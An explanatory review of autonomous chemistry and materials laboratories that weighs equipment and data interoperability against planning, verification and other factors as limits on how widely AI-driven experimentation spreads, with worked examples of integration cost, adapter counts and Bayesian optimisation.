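# Interoperability as the bottleneck on spreading AI-driven experimentation across laboratories

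## What an autonomous laboratory is and what moving one involves

In an autonomous, or self-driving, laboratory, software uses earlier results to choose the next experiment, and machines carry it out. Chemists and materials scientists use these laboratories to look for better catalysts, reaction conditions, battery electrolytes and thin films. They differ from older laboratory automation because software chooses the experiments. Maffettone, Friederich and colleagues (2023), in *What is missing in autonomous discovery*, contrast them with high-throughput experimentation, where robots also run experiments in bulk but people often design the whole batch beforehand.

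*Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) divides an autonomous laboratory into three parts: automated instruments, AI and orchestration software. The AI includes the planner, the algorithm or model that decides which experiment to run next. The orchestration software schedules and coordinates the instruments, robots and planner in one workflow. People still set the goal, refill the reagents and repair the machines.

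Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) report in *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* that Lila Sciences has raised roughly half a billion dollars for robotic laboratories and that Periodic Labs has raised $300 million in its first round. Yet many autonomous laboratories are still single installations that one group built around its own equipment and problem, and another group that wants one has to redo much of the engineering. The reasons are disputed, and a working example makes the dispute easier to follow.

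### One experiment, step by step

An autonomous laboratory works in a loop: it plans an experiment, prepares and runs it, measures and interprets the result, then plans the next one. In *La Agente Óptima*, Möller, Bai and colleagues (2026) put an AI agent in charge of such a loop. An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps by calling tools. This agent's tools included RoboChem-Flex, a low-cost chemistry platform with robotic samplers, syringe pumps and a reactor through which the reagents flow under a lamp. Its goal was to increase the yield of a reaction that attaches a small fluorine-containing group to an organic molecule. Yield is the amount of product as a percentage of the maximum the starting material could produce.

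Planning began with seven variables: which photocatalyst and which oxidant to use, how much of each, how much of the fluorine source, how long the mixture stays in the reactor, and how bright the light is. The agent first picked six deliberately varied experiments, then used Bayesian optimisation, the field's usual planning method, to choose most of the rest. This method fits a statistical model to the results so far. For every untried combination x, the model gives a predicted yield μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x), and a scoring rule combines them. A common rule is μ(x) + κσ(x), where a larger κ favours conditions with uncertain yields over those with high predicted yields. The combination with the highest score is the next experiment.

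To prepare a run, software translated the chosen reagents into the platform's identifiers, converted the reaction time into its units and added the fixed settings. The platform then pumped the mixture through the reactor, and a spectrometer recorded the signal from fluorine atoms in the outflow. Results arrived about once an hour.

The first run returned a yield of exactly zero, which could mean that no product had formed or that the analysis had missed the product's peak. At the operator's request, the agent checked the raw spectrum and found a strong signal elsewhere but nothing above the noise where the product should appear. The zero was therefore a real result that belonged in the model, and the next round of planning used it. After 23 valid experiments, the best yield was 58.8%, up from 30.0% in the six starting experiments.

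The same loop runs on very different machines. In *NIMO* (2026), which describes a software platform for materials research, a program reads yields from a chromatograph, proposes new conditions for a carbon-coupling reaction and sends them to a commercial synthesis robot. Möller and colleagues also used their own planning software on a second platform, RAISE, which mixes liquids and measures the angle at which a droplet meets a surface. The planner could be reused, but the connection could not, because RAISE and RoboChem-Flex exchange messages with the agent through different kinds of software bridge.

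### What has to match in a second laboratory

Suppose a second group wants to repeat the fluorine experiment with its own pumps, reactor and spectrometer. It must port the experiment, which means making a procedure, control program or trained model from one laboratory work in another. How hard this is depends on interoperability, the ability of equipment, software and data from different makers or groups to work together without custom engineering. The two setups have to match at five levels.

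At the most basic physical level, interoperability depends on labware and sample holders. A robot can carry a powder in a vial, but X-ray diffraction, as Maffettone and colleagues note, typically needs the powder as a flat surface or inside a capillary. A laboratory whose robot delivers vials therefore needs another machine or a person to prepare the powder for measurement. Liquids are easier to transfer because pipettes and tubing can move them between instruments.

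Instrument commands can also differ between laboratories. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two centrifuges, one that takes its speed in revolutions per minute and another that takes it as a multiple of gravity. Converting between the two requires the rotor's radius, because 3,000 revolutions per minute produces about 1,000 times gravity at 10 centimetres and about 1,500 at 15. A driver, the software that turns general commands into the commands one instrument accepts, can handle such differences, but somebody has to write it. An interface standard, an agreed way for instruments and software to describe themselves and exchange commands, would reduce that work if manufacturers adopted it. Even a correct description may not be specific enough. The one for RoboChem-Flex gave a light intensity of 0 to 100%, but the reactor's lamps accepted only five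 settings in that range.

A written procedure can change meaning even when its wording stays the same. The 24 hours in "Incubate for 24 hours" may start when the command goes out or when the chamber settles at its temperature. Yang and colleagues cite an incubator manual that advises waiting at least two hours after the display reaches the target. "Wash plate" is worse, because some plate washers take the height of the suction needle from a default for the type of plate, so a script that omits the height can wash differently on another machine.

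Data have to match in format and in meaning. Many instruments still write files in proprietary or binary formats that other software cannot readily open. Differences in meaning are harder to notice, and they caused trouble in the RAISE campaign even within one laboratory. The campaign's first script recorded every failed measurement as an angle of 180°. Two of the failures happened because a backlight had shifted and the camera software lost the droplet's outline. Both mixtures were close to the best ones found up to then, but the planner's model now ranked them among the worst. A second laboratory that received only the table of angles could not have told that these measurements had failed. It would also need metadata, which record the units, calibration, sample history and conditions behind each measurement. Nobody knows in advance exactly which metadata will be needed. Maffettone and colleagues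 give the example of ambient humidity, which a laboratory may leave out until a keen researcher notices that it matters.

The last level is permissions between institutions. RoboChem-Flex will not start any chemistry until a technician who has logged in locally certifies the layout of the vials, so an outside agent must wait for that technician even if its software works perfectly. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues add that questions of intellectual property and liability arise as soon as an agent at one institution controls an instrument at another. The agent also needs authority to act for a scientist, but few institutions would want to give it a long-lasting password with broad access.

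Some of these mismatches, such as a malformed command or a missing permission, usually stop the run. Others let it finish with a believable wrong answer, as when two laboratories start counting the 24 hours at different points or one stores a failure as an ordinary number. Yang and colleagues consider these silent failures more dangerous. A standard for commands alone could therefore connect two laboratories without making their results comparable.

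Matching instruments so that they work as one system takes time, money and skilled labour, together called the integration cost. A laboratory with five instruments may need five separate software interfaces plus custom code to join them, according to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026). In August 2026, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, announced a specification for connecting AI agents to laboratory devices and said that setting up and integrating hardware usually takes weeks, if not months. The company has an interest in the problem looking large, and its estimate is a general statement rather than a survey result.

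### Bottlenecks, and three outcomes to keep apart

A bottleneck is the factor whose improvement would raise the outcome most if all other factors stayed the same. Identifying the bottleneck therefore requires specifying the outcome first.

The fluorine campaign shows why. It lasted five days and eight hours. The platform was busy for 34 of those hours and idle for 94, mostly because of nights and a stop of nearly two days for hardware preparation, while the agent's own computing came to 2 hours 16 minutes. If the outcome is calendar time, a planner that chose the same experiments instantly would have saved two hours or so, and the waiting was the thing to attack. If the outcome is yield, the choice of experiments looks more important. A human-directed campaign on the same platform reached 70.9% in 50 experiments, and 63.9% for the same spending on consumables as the agent's 58.8%. (The comparison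 is a little hard on the agent, which spent 14 of its 23 runs pursuing greener conditions as well as yield.)

Debates about autonomous laboratories tend to run three outcomes together: speed, reuse and spread.

Speed is how much one laboratory finds out in a given time. Lee and colleagues break it into the number of experiments per unit of time, the information gained from each, and the efficiency of turning data into knowledge. Good planning can greatly increase speed. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026) describes a search through 4,500 catalyst formulations in which a planner raised the best yield from 71% to 88% after testing 107, while random choice reached 75%.

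Reuse is how easily a laboratory can switch to a new problem, and a design that increases speed may make switching harder. Lee and colleagues describe compact systems, which combine pumps, reactor and sensors in a single device, as easy to control but usually specific to one application. The alternative is separate stations with a robot that carries samples between them. This arrangement makes it easier to add new instruments but requires more complex robotics and software.

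Spread is the number of laboratories that exist, and a factor can limit it without affecting their speed. If a funder has a budget B, and each laboratory costs E for equipment and I for integration, the funder can pay for B / (E + I) laboratories. To use invented round figures, a budget of $12 million pays for 12 laboratories if equipment and integration cost $500,000 each per laboratory. Halving the integration cost raises the number to 16. Each laboratory still runs the same number of experiments a day, because integration is mainly a startup cost, and the price of writing a pump's driver doesn't affect how quickly commands reach the pump. If the integration cost instead stays at $500,000 and a new planner halves the number of experiments needed to reach a result, the laboratories become faster, but the budget still pays for only 12.

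So integration cost can be the main limit on how many laboratories adopt AI-driven experimentation even when planning, or the pace of the chemistry, is the main limit on how fast each one works. On these figures, the better planner would still lead to more total findings, since 12 laboratories at double speed produce more than 16 at the old speed.

The separation is less clean in practice, because B is not entirely fixed. Canty, Bennett and colleagues, in *Democratization of autonomous chemical and materials research with self-driving labs*, describe a circular problem in which few existing systems are relevant enough to industry to attract widespread funding, but impressive demonstrations need funding. Better planning could break the circle by producing results that attract money, which could increase the number of laboratories without making any of them easier to assemble. Much of the disagreement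 among the following positions is about whether this indirect route is stronger than the direct one.

### Five answers

Builders of autonomous laboratories and their observers give five main answers to the question of what limits the spread:

- Mismatched equipment, software and data force each group to repeat the same engineering, a case that Joress, DeCost and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a composable, modular laboratory ecosystem for autonomous materials research and development*, make on grounds of cost and that *A Grassroots Network and Community Roadmap for Interconnected Autonomous Science Laboratories* (2025) takes up with a plan for linking sites.
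- Planning and reasoning are the limit, since a laboratory is of little use to scientists who need a specialist to set up and supervise every campaign, the dependence that Möller and colleagues built their agent to remove.
- The hard part is physical work and verification (establishing that a reported result is true and correctly described), and Ferreira da Silva and colleagues, who a year earlier had stressed the isolation of laboratories, now put verification first.
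- A few large central facilities could serve many users and make a common standard unnecessary, an approach that the US standards institute, NIST, sets beside a modular, standards-based one in its vision for a national centre.
- AI agents will write the missing connections themselves, a prospect that Canty and colleagues raise for the "glue" software that researchers now produce by hand.

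## The case that fragmented equipment, software and data limit the spread

People who blame mismatched equipment, software and data for the slow spread of autonomous laboratories reason roughly as follows:

1. Planners are already reusable, so a new laboratory can adopt an existing one.
2. Every new laboratory has to rebuild the links between its software and its instruments.
3. Building those links takes specialists, who are scarce.
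4. The number of laboratories therefore grows slowly, even if planners keep improving.

AISLE, a network of researchers, many of them at US national laboratories, makes one of the fullest versions of this case in its 2025 roadmap, *A Grassroots Network and Community Roadmap for Interconnected Autonomous Science Laboratories*. The roadmap describes today's autonomous laboratories as "isolated islands" that cannot collaborate across institutions. The causes it lists include proprietary control systems that give outside software little access, and instruments that were not designed for networked automation. Its first milestone is a common set of vendor-neutral interfaces.

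Other sources make the same complaint. NIST's *Development of Standards to Support a Modular and Autonomous Laboratory Ecosystem* traces the problem to a century of instruments built for human operators. Connecting them to AI has so far relied on "fragile hacks rather than robust interfaces", and NIST calls the lack of a standard ecosystem a major obstacle to industrial adoption. *UniLabOS* (2025), a paper on a laboratory control platform from the company DP Technology and several Chinese universities and institutes, describes the drivers and connecting code that each new device often requires as a "prohibitive integration tax". Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026), who propose a Lab Agent Protocol in *LAP*, write that every system rebuilds the link between AI agent and instrument "from scratch". Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write in *Self-Building Labs* that existing laboratories run only the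 procedures they were built for, and that adapting them takes extensive manual engineering.

Each of these groups is also offering a solution: a network, a standard, a platform or a protocol. Their agreement is good evidence of what builders struggle with, but weaker evidence that these problems limit how many laboratories adopt AI-driven experimentation. AISLE's own 2026 roadmap puts verification first.

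### How well the premises hold

Planning methods transfer well between laboratories. Maffettone and colleagues observed in 2023 that software and data tools serve a wide range of research, while hardware has to suit the specific problem. Planning software may need very little information about the equipment. *AlabOS* (Fei, Rendy and colleagues, 2024) describes the control software of A-Lab, an autonomous laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory that makes inorganic powders. The software accepts each experiment as a structured file and handles it the same way whether a person or an AI submitted it. A user can write a single function that submits experiments and retrieves the results, then pass that function to existing planning software.

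NIST, however, says algorithms are hard to move between autonomous systems. Both accounts can be true because, as with RAISE, the planner can move to another system but its connection cannot. NIST wants a common language for stating experimental problems, modelled on the Atomic Simulation Environment, which lets researchers describe a simulation once and run it in different programs.

Evidence of a shortage of specialists is easy to find, but it is not specific enough for this argument. According to *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)* (2025), success typically depends on a team that closely combines expertise in the scientific field, data science and robotics. The AISLE roadmap adds software engineering, networking and laboratory safety to the skills required. The Pistoia Alliance, a life-science research association, surveyed 206 experts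 for *Lab of the Future 2025* (2025). Its announcement of the results (2025) reports that 34% cited a lack of people as a barrier to adopting AI, up from 23% a year earlier.

But these people do more than write drivers. *AI+MPS* predicts that users of autonomous laboratories will need even more hands-on experience, because they have to know how experiments go wrong. A standard would save a robotics engineer some work, but the laboratory would still need a chemist who can tell a failed measurement from a true yield of zero.

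The conclusion also depends on how much of a laboratory's cost is integration. In the earlier example integration was half the cost, and halving it paid for a third more laboratories. If equipment instead costs $900,000 and integration $100,000, a $12 million budget still pays for only 12 laboratories after the same halving, with some money left over. Maffettone and colleagues call the physical platform generally the most capital-intensive part of an autonomous laboratory, which favours the second set of figures. However, they include custom automation hardware in that part, and some of it exists only because the instruments don't fit together. Supporters of this case mostly assert that integration is expensive without measuring its share of the total cost.

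Canty and colleagues give integration a smaller role, as one part of a cycle of weak demonstrations and scarce funding. Incomplete integration makes laboratories inflexible and hard to understand, which puts off scientific and industrial partners. Either a standard or outside funding could break the cycle.

### Counting the adapters

The argument for a standard uses a simple calculation that Zhu and colleagues borrow from software. Suppose n control programs each need to operate m types of instrument. Without a standard, every pairing needs its own adapter, a driver written for that program and that instrument, for a total of n × m. With a standard, each program and each instrument type needs only one adapter, for a total of n + m. Ten programs and 16 instrument types require 160 adapters without a standard and 26 with one. With the standard, adding an eleventh program takes one new adapter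 instead of 16.

A standard reduces the number of adapters needed only when several groups take part. A single laboratory with one program and 16 instrument types needs 16 adapters without a standard and 17 with one, so following the standard adds slightly to its work unless somebody else has already written the adapters. With two programs, the total is 32 without a standard and 18 with one.

A standard also saves work only if the laboratories own similar equipment. If each of ten laboratories has eight instrument types in common with the others and eight of its own, there are 88 types in all, and a standard reduces the number of adapters needed from 160 to 98. If the laboratories have no types in common, a standard raises the number to 170. Real laboratories probably share some types but not all, since hardware has to suit the research problem.

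The arithmetic also assumes that one description of an instrument covers everything any user needs from it. One group may need only a command to start an X-ray scan and a file at the end, while another needs the detector's raw counts and the date of its last calibration. If the standard leaves these out, the second group has to write its own adapter. If each of the ten programs needed special adapters for four of the 16 instrument types, the total would rise from 26 to 66, which is still far below 160 but reduces the saving by almost a third.

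Zhu and colleagues try to address this problem in LAP, largely through fuller descriptions. Each instrument has a signed digital card that lists its capabilities, physical limits, calibration state and the hazard class of each operation. An agent first reserves the instrument so that no other agent can use it at the same time. The agent can then state a goal in ordinary language. Software on the instrument's side replies with a proposal that gives a value for every parameter, and nothing runs until the agent submits that proposal. Hazardous or irreversible steps also need a person's approval, which is valid only for that task and those parameters. The result includes its unit, calibration reference and uncertainty, so it is clear whether "25" means degrees, kilopascals or counts per second.

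Zhu and colleagues published LAP in June 2026 as a design with no implementation, and they argued for its benefits from its architecture without testing them empirically. LAP also only partly meets the assumption about a single description, because nobody has yet settled the vocabulary for classes of instrument. Two laboratories that label the same kind of diffractometer differently would not find each other's machines.

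### What A-Lab had to connect

Zhu and colleagues use A-Lab to show the burden of custom links. Its robots weigh and mix powders, heat them in furnaces, grind the product and identify it by X-ray diffraction. Fei and colleagues list 28 devices of 16 types, with a separate piece of Python code for each type. Zhu and colleagues count these as 16 hand-written adapters to physical instruments, but that is too many, because four of the types, covering seven devices, have no electronic link to any equipment. One of the four keeps count of clean sample holders and alerts a person when they run out. That leaves 12 types, covering 21 devices.

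Those 12 types still communicate in six different ways. The box furnaces, for example, use an industrial protocol over a serial cable, while the tube furnaces use remote calls over the network. A universal standard could have removed only some of this work. Four of the 12 types, including the shaker and the cap dispenser, run on Arduino boards, cheap programmable controllers popular with hobbyists, and no manufacturer was going to supply a standard interface for such equipment. The other eight types cover seven commercial products, because two robot arms of the same model have separate code for their different jobs. Interfaces supplied by manufacturers could therefore have replaced at most eight of the original 16 pieces of code.

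Laboratories also need more than adapters to make the devices work as one system. Fei and colleagues count 32 routines in A-Lab's tasks that handle errors with a person's help. Fifteen belong to the step that recovers powder after heating, and 11 belong to diffraction. The powder step had run 2,818 times, with errors in about 4% of runs. A standard for commands would not supply the routines that laboratories need for events such as a robot arm failing to pick up a sample.

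The number of devices is also a poor measure of the work needed to connect them. Connecting a weighing scale presumably takes much less work than connecting A-Lab's powder-dosing system, which has 192 sample positions. Once the links existed, the laboratory could reuse them, and it made and measured about 3,500 samples in a year and a half. A-Lab is therefore better evidence that integration requires upfront work than that it slows a finished laboratory.

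### What practitioners report

Surveys of practitioners give the argument some support, although most were designed to answer a slightly different question. The closest match is a Toyota Research Institute survey of materials researchers, which received 102 responses in spring 2023 and is reported in *Autonomous laboratories for accelerated materials discovery* (Hung, Yager and colleagues, 2024). Fifty-five of the experimental researchers named the step that most limited the pace of their work, and Hung and colleagues sorted the answers into seven categories. One was integration, defined as developing software and hardware frameworks and interfaces. Several respondents raised it, citing problems such as "compatibility between different instruments". Others named battery assembly, polymer synthesis or thin-film measurement, and Hung and colleagues concluded that the automation a laboratory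 needs depends on its workflow. The automation experts they interviewed supported the argument more directly, saying that single operations such as heating and mixing are often simple but linking them is hard.

The wording of the question may have reduced the number of people who mentioned integration. According to the supplement to *Autonomous laboratories for accelerated materials discovery*, respondents were asked for the bottleneck in their current workflow and given two examples, both about preparing samples. A researcher who works by hand has no robots to integrate and so no reason to mention the problem. Recruitment probably had the opposite effect, since the institute sent the survey to its collaborators and advertised it on social media, which favoured people already familiar with automation. The question was also about speed rather than spread. Finding out what limits spread would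 require asking groups that considered building an autonomous laboratory and decided against it.

In the Pistoia Alliance's life sciences survey of 206 experts, 57% named data silos as a barrier to making the best use of laboratory data, more than named any other barrier. That figure had fallen by 9% since 2023. It covers laboratories of all kinds, most of which are presumably not autonomous.

Companies that sell laboratory software report similar complaints, though they have a commercial interest in doing so. In a May 2025 survey by one such company, IDBS, 30% of biopharmaceutical respondents listed poor integration among the biggest problems with their data systems, according to R&D World. Slightly more listed limited scalability (34%) and lack of flexibility (31%). Laboratory leaders in a 2026 survey by another vendor, Cenevo, ranked lack of integration between systems first, according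 to the trade magazine CLP.

Integration is a common complaint, but usually one of several. At *ThinkFactory 2025* (2025), a workshop on autonomous laboratories with more than 50 participants, the priorities included stronger interoperability standards, clearer benchmarks to demonstrate the laboratories' value, and better access for experimentalists who cannot program.

### Why existing standards have not solved the problem

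One objection is that laboratories already have standards. According to *Chemputation and the Standardization of Chemical Informatics*, SiLA 2, an open standard for controlling laboratory devices, came out in 2019. It gives each instrument a machine-readable description of its commands and lets software find new instruments on the local network. If only a common interface were missing, autonomous laboratories should have had time to multiply by now.

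Supporters of the argument can reply that no existing standard covers a whole laboratory. Zhu and colleagues review the main ones:

| Standard | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| SiLA 2 | Commands and live readings for laboratory devices | Safety limits, reservations, uncertainty of results |
| OPC UA with LADS | Industrial communication, extended to laboratory equipment | New procedures put together while the system is running |
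| SCPI | Text commands for electronic test equipment | Instruments for chemistry and the life sciences |
| EPICS | Control signals at particle accelerators and synchrotrons | A description of what the whole instrument can do |
| AnIML | Records of finished analytical measurements | Any control of the instrument |
| Allotrope | Detailed archives of measurements and their conditions | Any control of the instrument; full tools require membership |

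A laboratory with varied equipment may need several of these standards at once, but competing standards can still require fewer connections than no standard. If ten control programs each support three standards, and each of 16 instrument types follows one of them, the total is 30 + 16 = 46 connections, compared with 160 without a standard.

Partial adoption does more damage, because a laboratory still has to write an adapter for any instrument that doesn't follow a standard. *Control of parallelized bioreactors I* describes using SiLA 2 to connect devices from several makers. The system of 48 small bioreactors used a proprietary protocol over a serial cable, so the team had to write the SiLA 2 translation itself, although other SiLA 2 software could then use it. Five years after SiLA 2's release, Fei and colleagues did not include it among the protocols they listed for A-Lab.

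*The ADePT framework for assessing autonomous laboratory robotics* is more favourable, reporting that SiLA 2 has matured and reduced the need for custom code. But many instruments lack a mature description in such a standard, and translating the output of older devices into a common format takes a lot of work. Differences between versions also make the connections harder to maintain.

Manufacturers have reasons both to support and to resist a shared standard. The Techpolitik blog post *Self-driving labs = infrastructure, not just intelligence* argues that they profit from lock-in, which makes it costly for customers to switch to another maker's equipment. Laboratories have no money to spare for compatibility with systems they do not control, and a standard saves no adapters until a second control program uses it. NIST hopes that manufacturers will favour a standard because it would reduce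 the cost and liability of custom engineering and secure them a customer base. But that customer base appears only once enough laboratories ask for the standard, and they have little reason to ask while few instruments support it. Techpolitik doubts that publishing a specification will be enough, and expects standardisation to come from the software that runs the laboratory.

Some standards have spread widely. Plates with many small wells have an agreed footprint of 127.76 by 85.48 millimetres, so the same plate fits liquid handlers, plate readers and centrifuges from different makers. At the NSLS-II synchrotron at Brookhaven, 26 of 28 beamlines run a common software layer called Bluesky, which other synchrotrons have also adopted. Manufacturers can easily meet the plate standard, and a synchrotron has one operator that can choose software for many instruments. Standards are harder to spread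 among independent laboratories, which buy complicated equipment from competing makers and have no common operator to choose their software.

Standards for AI agents may fragment in the same way. Three already exist: LAP, the similar Science Context Protocol, which routes requests through a central hub, and Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard. Zhu and colleagues try to avoid competing with the older standards by placing LAP on top of them, so that a thin adapter can translate its requests into SiLA 2 or a manufacturer's own commands. Laboratories could write and share these adapters without waiting for the manufacturers, but at first they would still have to do the work themselves.

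### China's standards programme

On 21 August 2026 the city of Beijing released a framework of standards for autonomous laboratories, as Shen Chunlei (沈春蕾, 2026) reported in *北京市发布自主实验室标准框架*. Beijing had also recently secured approval to start work on China's first national standard in the field. Shen lists inconsistent hardware interfaces and isolated data among the problems, along with safety risks and a lack of criteria for evaluating the laboratories. The framework has four layers. A device layer removes differences between instruments' interfaces and captures their data, and a management layer allocates tasks, permissions and computing power. Above them, an experiment layer turns a scientific task into steps that machines can carry out, and a safety layer applies controls throughout.

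The national standards institute followed in October with a proposed system of standards and a staged plan for developing them. Li Jingjing (李晶晶, 2026), in *减少重复开发和建设成本，我国启动自主实验室标准体系研制工作*, gives a reason close to NIST's, that equipment and software from different makers do not share a language and take time and effort to connect. The institute is working with universities, research organisations and companies on terminology, device interfaces and experimental data to reduce repeated development.

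These standards are still only planned, and their effect on how many laboratories adopt AI-driven experimentation is unknown. A national programme could concentrate demand as scattered research groups cannot, especially if public laboratories required new equipment to meet the standards. Neither Shen nor Li mentions such a requirement. Beijing next plans to publish standards, choose model projects and run pilots, with an open call for research topics in fields from materials science to crop breeding.

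## The case that planning and reasoning are the limit

Common standards would let more laboratories run the kinds of experiment that autonomous laboratories already run. People who think planning is the limit doubt that more of those experiments are worth running. Most autonomous laboratories adjust a few variables within ranges that a person chose, so connecting many of them would mostly produce more narrow searches.

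The droplet experiments on RAISE probably fell short because the search covered too few ingredients. In *La Agente Óptima*, Müller and colleagues wanted a mixture of ethanol and a detergent whose droplets would meet the surface at 65°. Over 27 evaluations the best angle fell from 71.4° to 68.1°, and a final experiment with as much ethanol as the platform could mix reached 67.8°. The agent concluded that these two ingredients probably could not reach 65° in any proportion, and it recommended changing them. Even with perfect interoperability, a second RAISE would have searched the same two ingredients and missed the target too.

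On this view, better hypotheses would make every experiment worth more. In *Human and LLM Collaboration for Accelerated Materials Synthesis and Discovery*, Bassen, Stiles and colleagues (2026) write that AI tools have helped materials researchers predict new materials much faster, but discovery has lagged because it is hard to design reaction sequences that reliably make them.

Planning could also limit how many laboratories exist. Müller and colleagues point out that scientists typically need programming skills and knowledge of optimisation to set up a campaign, connect the optimiser to the equipment and interpret its choices. A group without a specialist may see little reason to buy an autonomous laboratory, however easily its instruments fit together. (Connecting the optimiser to the equipment is an interoperability problem, so this complaint partly supports the other side.)

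### How Bayesian optimisation chooses an experiment

Suppose a chemist wants to find the temperature between 50 and 90 °C that gives the highest yield. Experiments have given yields of 40% at 50 °C and 60% at 90 °C. The planner can choose 60, 70 or 80 °C next.

The planner first fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar conditions give similar results. In this example, the starting assumptions are that yields are typically around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and that the correlation between the yields at two temperatures d degrees apart is exp(−d² / (2 × 20²)). The correlation is therefore 0.88 at 10 degrees apart and 0.14 at 40. This example ignores measurement error to keep the arithmetic short.

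From these assumptions and the two results, the model calculates μ and σ for each untried temperature, and the planner scores it as μ + κσ:

| Temperature | Predicted yield (μ) | Uncertainty (σ) | Score if κ = 1 | Score if κ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 °C | 43.5 | 8.4 | 52.0 | 60.4 |
| 70 °C | 50.0 | 11.9 | 61.9 | 73.7 |
| 80 °C | 56.5 | 8.4 | 64.9 | 73.3 |

With κ = 1 the planner picks 80 °C, which has the highest predicted yield. With κ = 2 it picks 70 °C, where the prediction is least certain because both earlier experiments are 20 degrees away.

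Suppose the laboratory tests 70 °C and gets 72%. The planner refits the model with all three results. The predictions rise to 71.3% for 80 °C and 58.4% for 60 °C, each with an uncertainty of only 2.7. With κ = 2, the scores are 76.7 and 63.8, so the planner picks 80 °C next. The loop continues until the budget runs out or no untried temperature looks promising.

A person made most of the important decisions before this loop began: to vary the temperature and not the solvent, to stay between 50 and 90 °C, and to maximize yield. If the reaction needs a different catalyst, running more rounds won't show that.

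### How many experiments a planner saves

Researchers often measure a planner's benefit by its acceleration factor, the number of experiments a reference method needs to reach a target divided by the number the planner needs. If random choice takes 60 experiments to reach the target yield and the planner takes 10, the factor is 6.

*Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviews 42 studies containing 63 benchmarks. It lists 33 acceleration factors, ranging from 1.3 to 100 with a median of 6. It summarises the median as reaching top results six times faster than random sampling, but only 19 of the 33 factors use random sampling as the reference, and their median is 5. The others compare the planner with a regular grid, an evenly spread sample, a person or another algorithm. Only seven of the 33 come from physical experiments run for the comparison. For the rest,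 the planner searched a table of old results or a computer model.

The speedup also depends on the target. In one search for tough mechanical structures, the baseline was a grid of 600 designs. The planner matched the best design on the grid 18 times faster, but the speedup rises to 56 times if the target is the best design the planner found.

Adesiji and colleagues report that the factor tends to rise with the number of variables. Each added variable multiplies the combinations that random sampling has to search. With ten settings per variable, three variables give 1,000 combinations and six give a million. The trend in their table is loose, though, with a median of 2.5 for the seven values with up to three variables, 10 for the 13 with four, and 7.4 for the 13 with five to ten. The table also supports the complaint about narrow searches, because 20 of the 33 values come from problems with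 four variables or fewer and none from a problem with more than ten.

A planner's advantage fades as experiments accumulate. When Adesiji and colleagues compared the best results after equal numbers of experiments, the planner's lead over random choice usually peaked at 10 to 20 experiments per variable, or 40 to 80 for a problem with four variables. After that, random sampling catches up because it has covered most of the space. A network of laboratories that ran thousands of experiments on such a problem would gain little from either a better planner or the extra experiments.

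These figures mostly measure the benefit of having a planner at all, and autonomous laboratories already have one. Whether planning is the bottleneck depends on how much a better planner would add. Three values in the table compare an improved method with standard Bayesian optimisation. Adjusting the model's settings during the campaign gave a factor of 1.4, a different kind of statistical model gave 8, and supplying the planner with the results of mechanical simulations gave 10. The gains of 8 and 10 are impressive compared with the earlier example, where halving the integration cost paid for a third more laboratories. But three comparisons on selected problems are too few to establish a typical gain.

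Knowledge seems to help most at the start of a search. Adesiji and colleagues describe a contest in which 50 expert chemists and an optimiser looked for the best conditions for the same reaction. The chemists' yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments. By the 15th, the optimiser was ahead on average, and within 50 experiments it found the best conditions, which none of the chemists did. A planner that started with the chemists' knowledge and kept searching as the optimiser did might beat both.

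### Whether planners really are reusable

The interoperability case depends on planners already moving easily between laboratories, which is largely true of the code itself. General packages such as BoTorch and Ax are available to anyone, and Atlas adds features for experimental science. Müller and colleagues' optimisation service handled five computational searches as well as RoboChem-Flex and RAISE. Nobody appears to have counted how many laboratories use such packages unchanged.

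The description of the problem is harder to reuse. In one of the computational searches, Müller and colleagues' agent looked for porous materials that could separate xenon from krypton. The optimiser worked as intended, but the agent first posed the problem badly. It treated the material's overall topology, nodes and connecting edges as independent choices, which gave 2,800 combinations, only 420 of them valid. The agent then kept its earlier results and rebuilt the search as a list of compatible sets.

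RAISE had a similar fault. Its search space allowed up to 60% ethanol, although the platform could mix only about 50%. When the planner suggested a mixture above that limit, the script recorded an angle of 180°, the same value it used for failed measurements, and the planner's next eight suggestions all stayed below 20% ethanol. The best result eventually came from the highest concentration the platform could mix.

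Even a well-described problem may need a different statistical model. Adesiji and colleagues list one study of a four-variable problem in which the acceleration factor was 2, 4 or 8, depending on the model. The distance over which results stay similar, set at 20 degrees in the temperature example, also matters. On two sets of materials data, an optimiser that considered several such distances at once needed 40% fewer trials than versions that estimated the distance in standard ways.

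Language models may remove some of this work. In *Bayesian Optimization of Catalysis with In-Context Learning*, Ramos, Michtavy and colleagues (2026) use these models to make the predictions, so a chemist can describe experiments in ordinary language without training a model or converting molecules into numbers. Planners trained on data pooled from several laboratories could also start with better assumptions.

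The premise therefore needs qualifying. Laboratories can share a planner's code, but somebody has to set it up again for each new research question, even if the laboratory keeps the same instruments.

### AI agents as planners

AI agents could take over both setting up and choosing experiments, and their results are the best available evidence of how much planning still needs to improve. The early evidence was discouraging. In *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, Gupta, Hartford and Liu shuffled the results they gave to open-source language models, so that the results no longer matched the experiments. The models performed just as well as they had with the correct results, which means they had not been learning from them. Classical optimisers consistently did better than the models.

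Later models have done better in some searches. Cissé, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Can we automate scientific reasoning in closed-loop experiments using large language models?*, found that language models working without an optimiser did best when they chose one experiment at a time and saw each result before choosing the next. In some settings they matched or beat a language model combined with Bayesian optimisation.

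The same group in Liverpool then compared a language model with expert chemists on a catalysis problem with 25 variables, giving each side 160 experiments. Yeow, Xiao and colleagues describe the trial in *Large language models do not replace chemists in a closed-loop catalysis experiment*, and Müller and colleagues summarise its outcome. The model concentrated on a narrow group of formulations and made reasoning errors that only human inspection caught. The chemists tried more varied formulations and found a catalyst that was more active on average than those from two separate runs of the model. Better reasoning improved the result with the same number of experiments, but it took the chemists 34.7 person-hours, while the model spent about one hour on reasoning and ran experiments at twice the rate.

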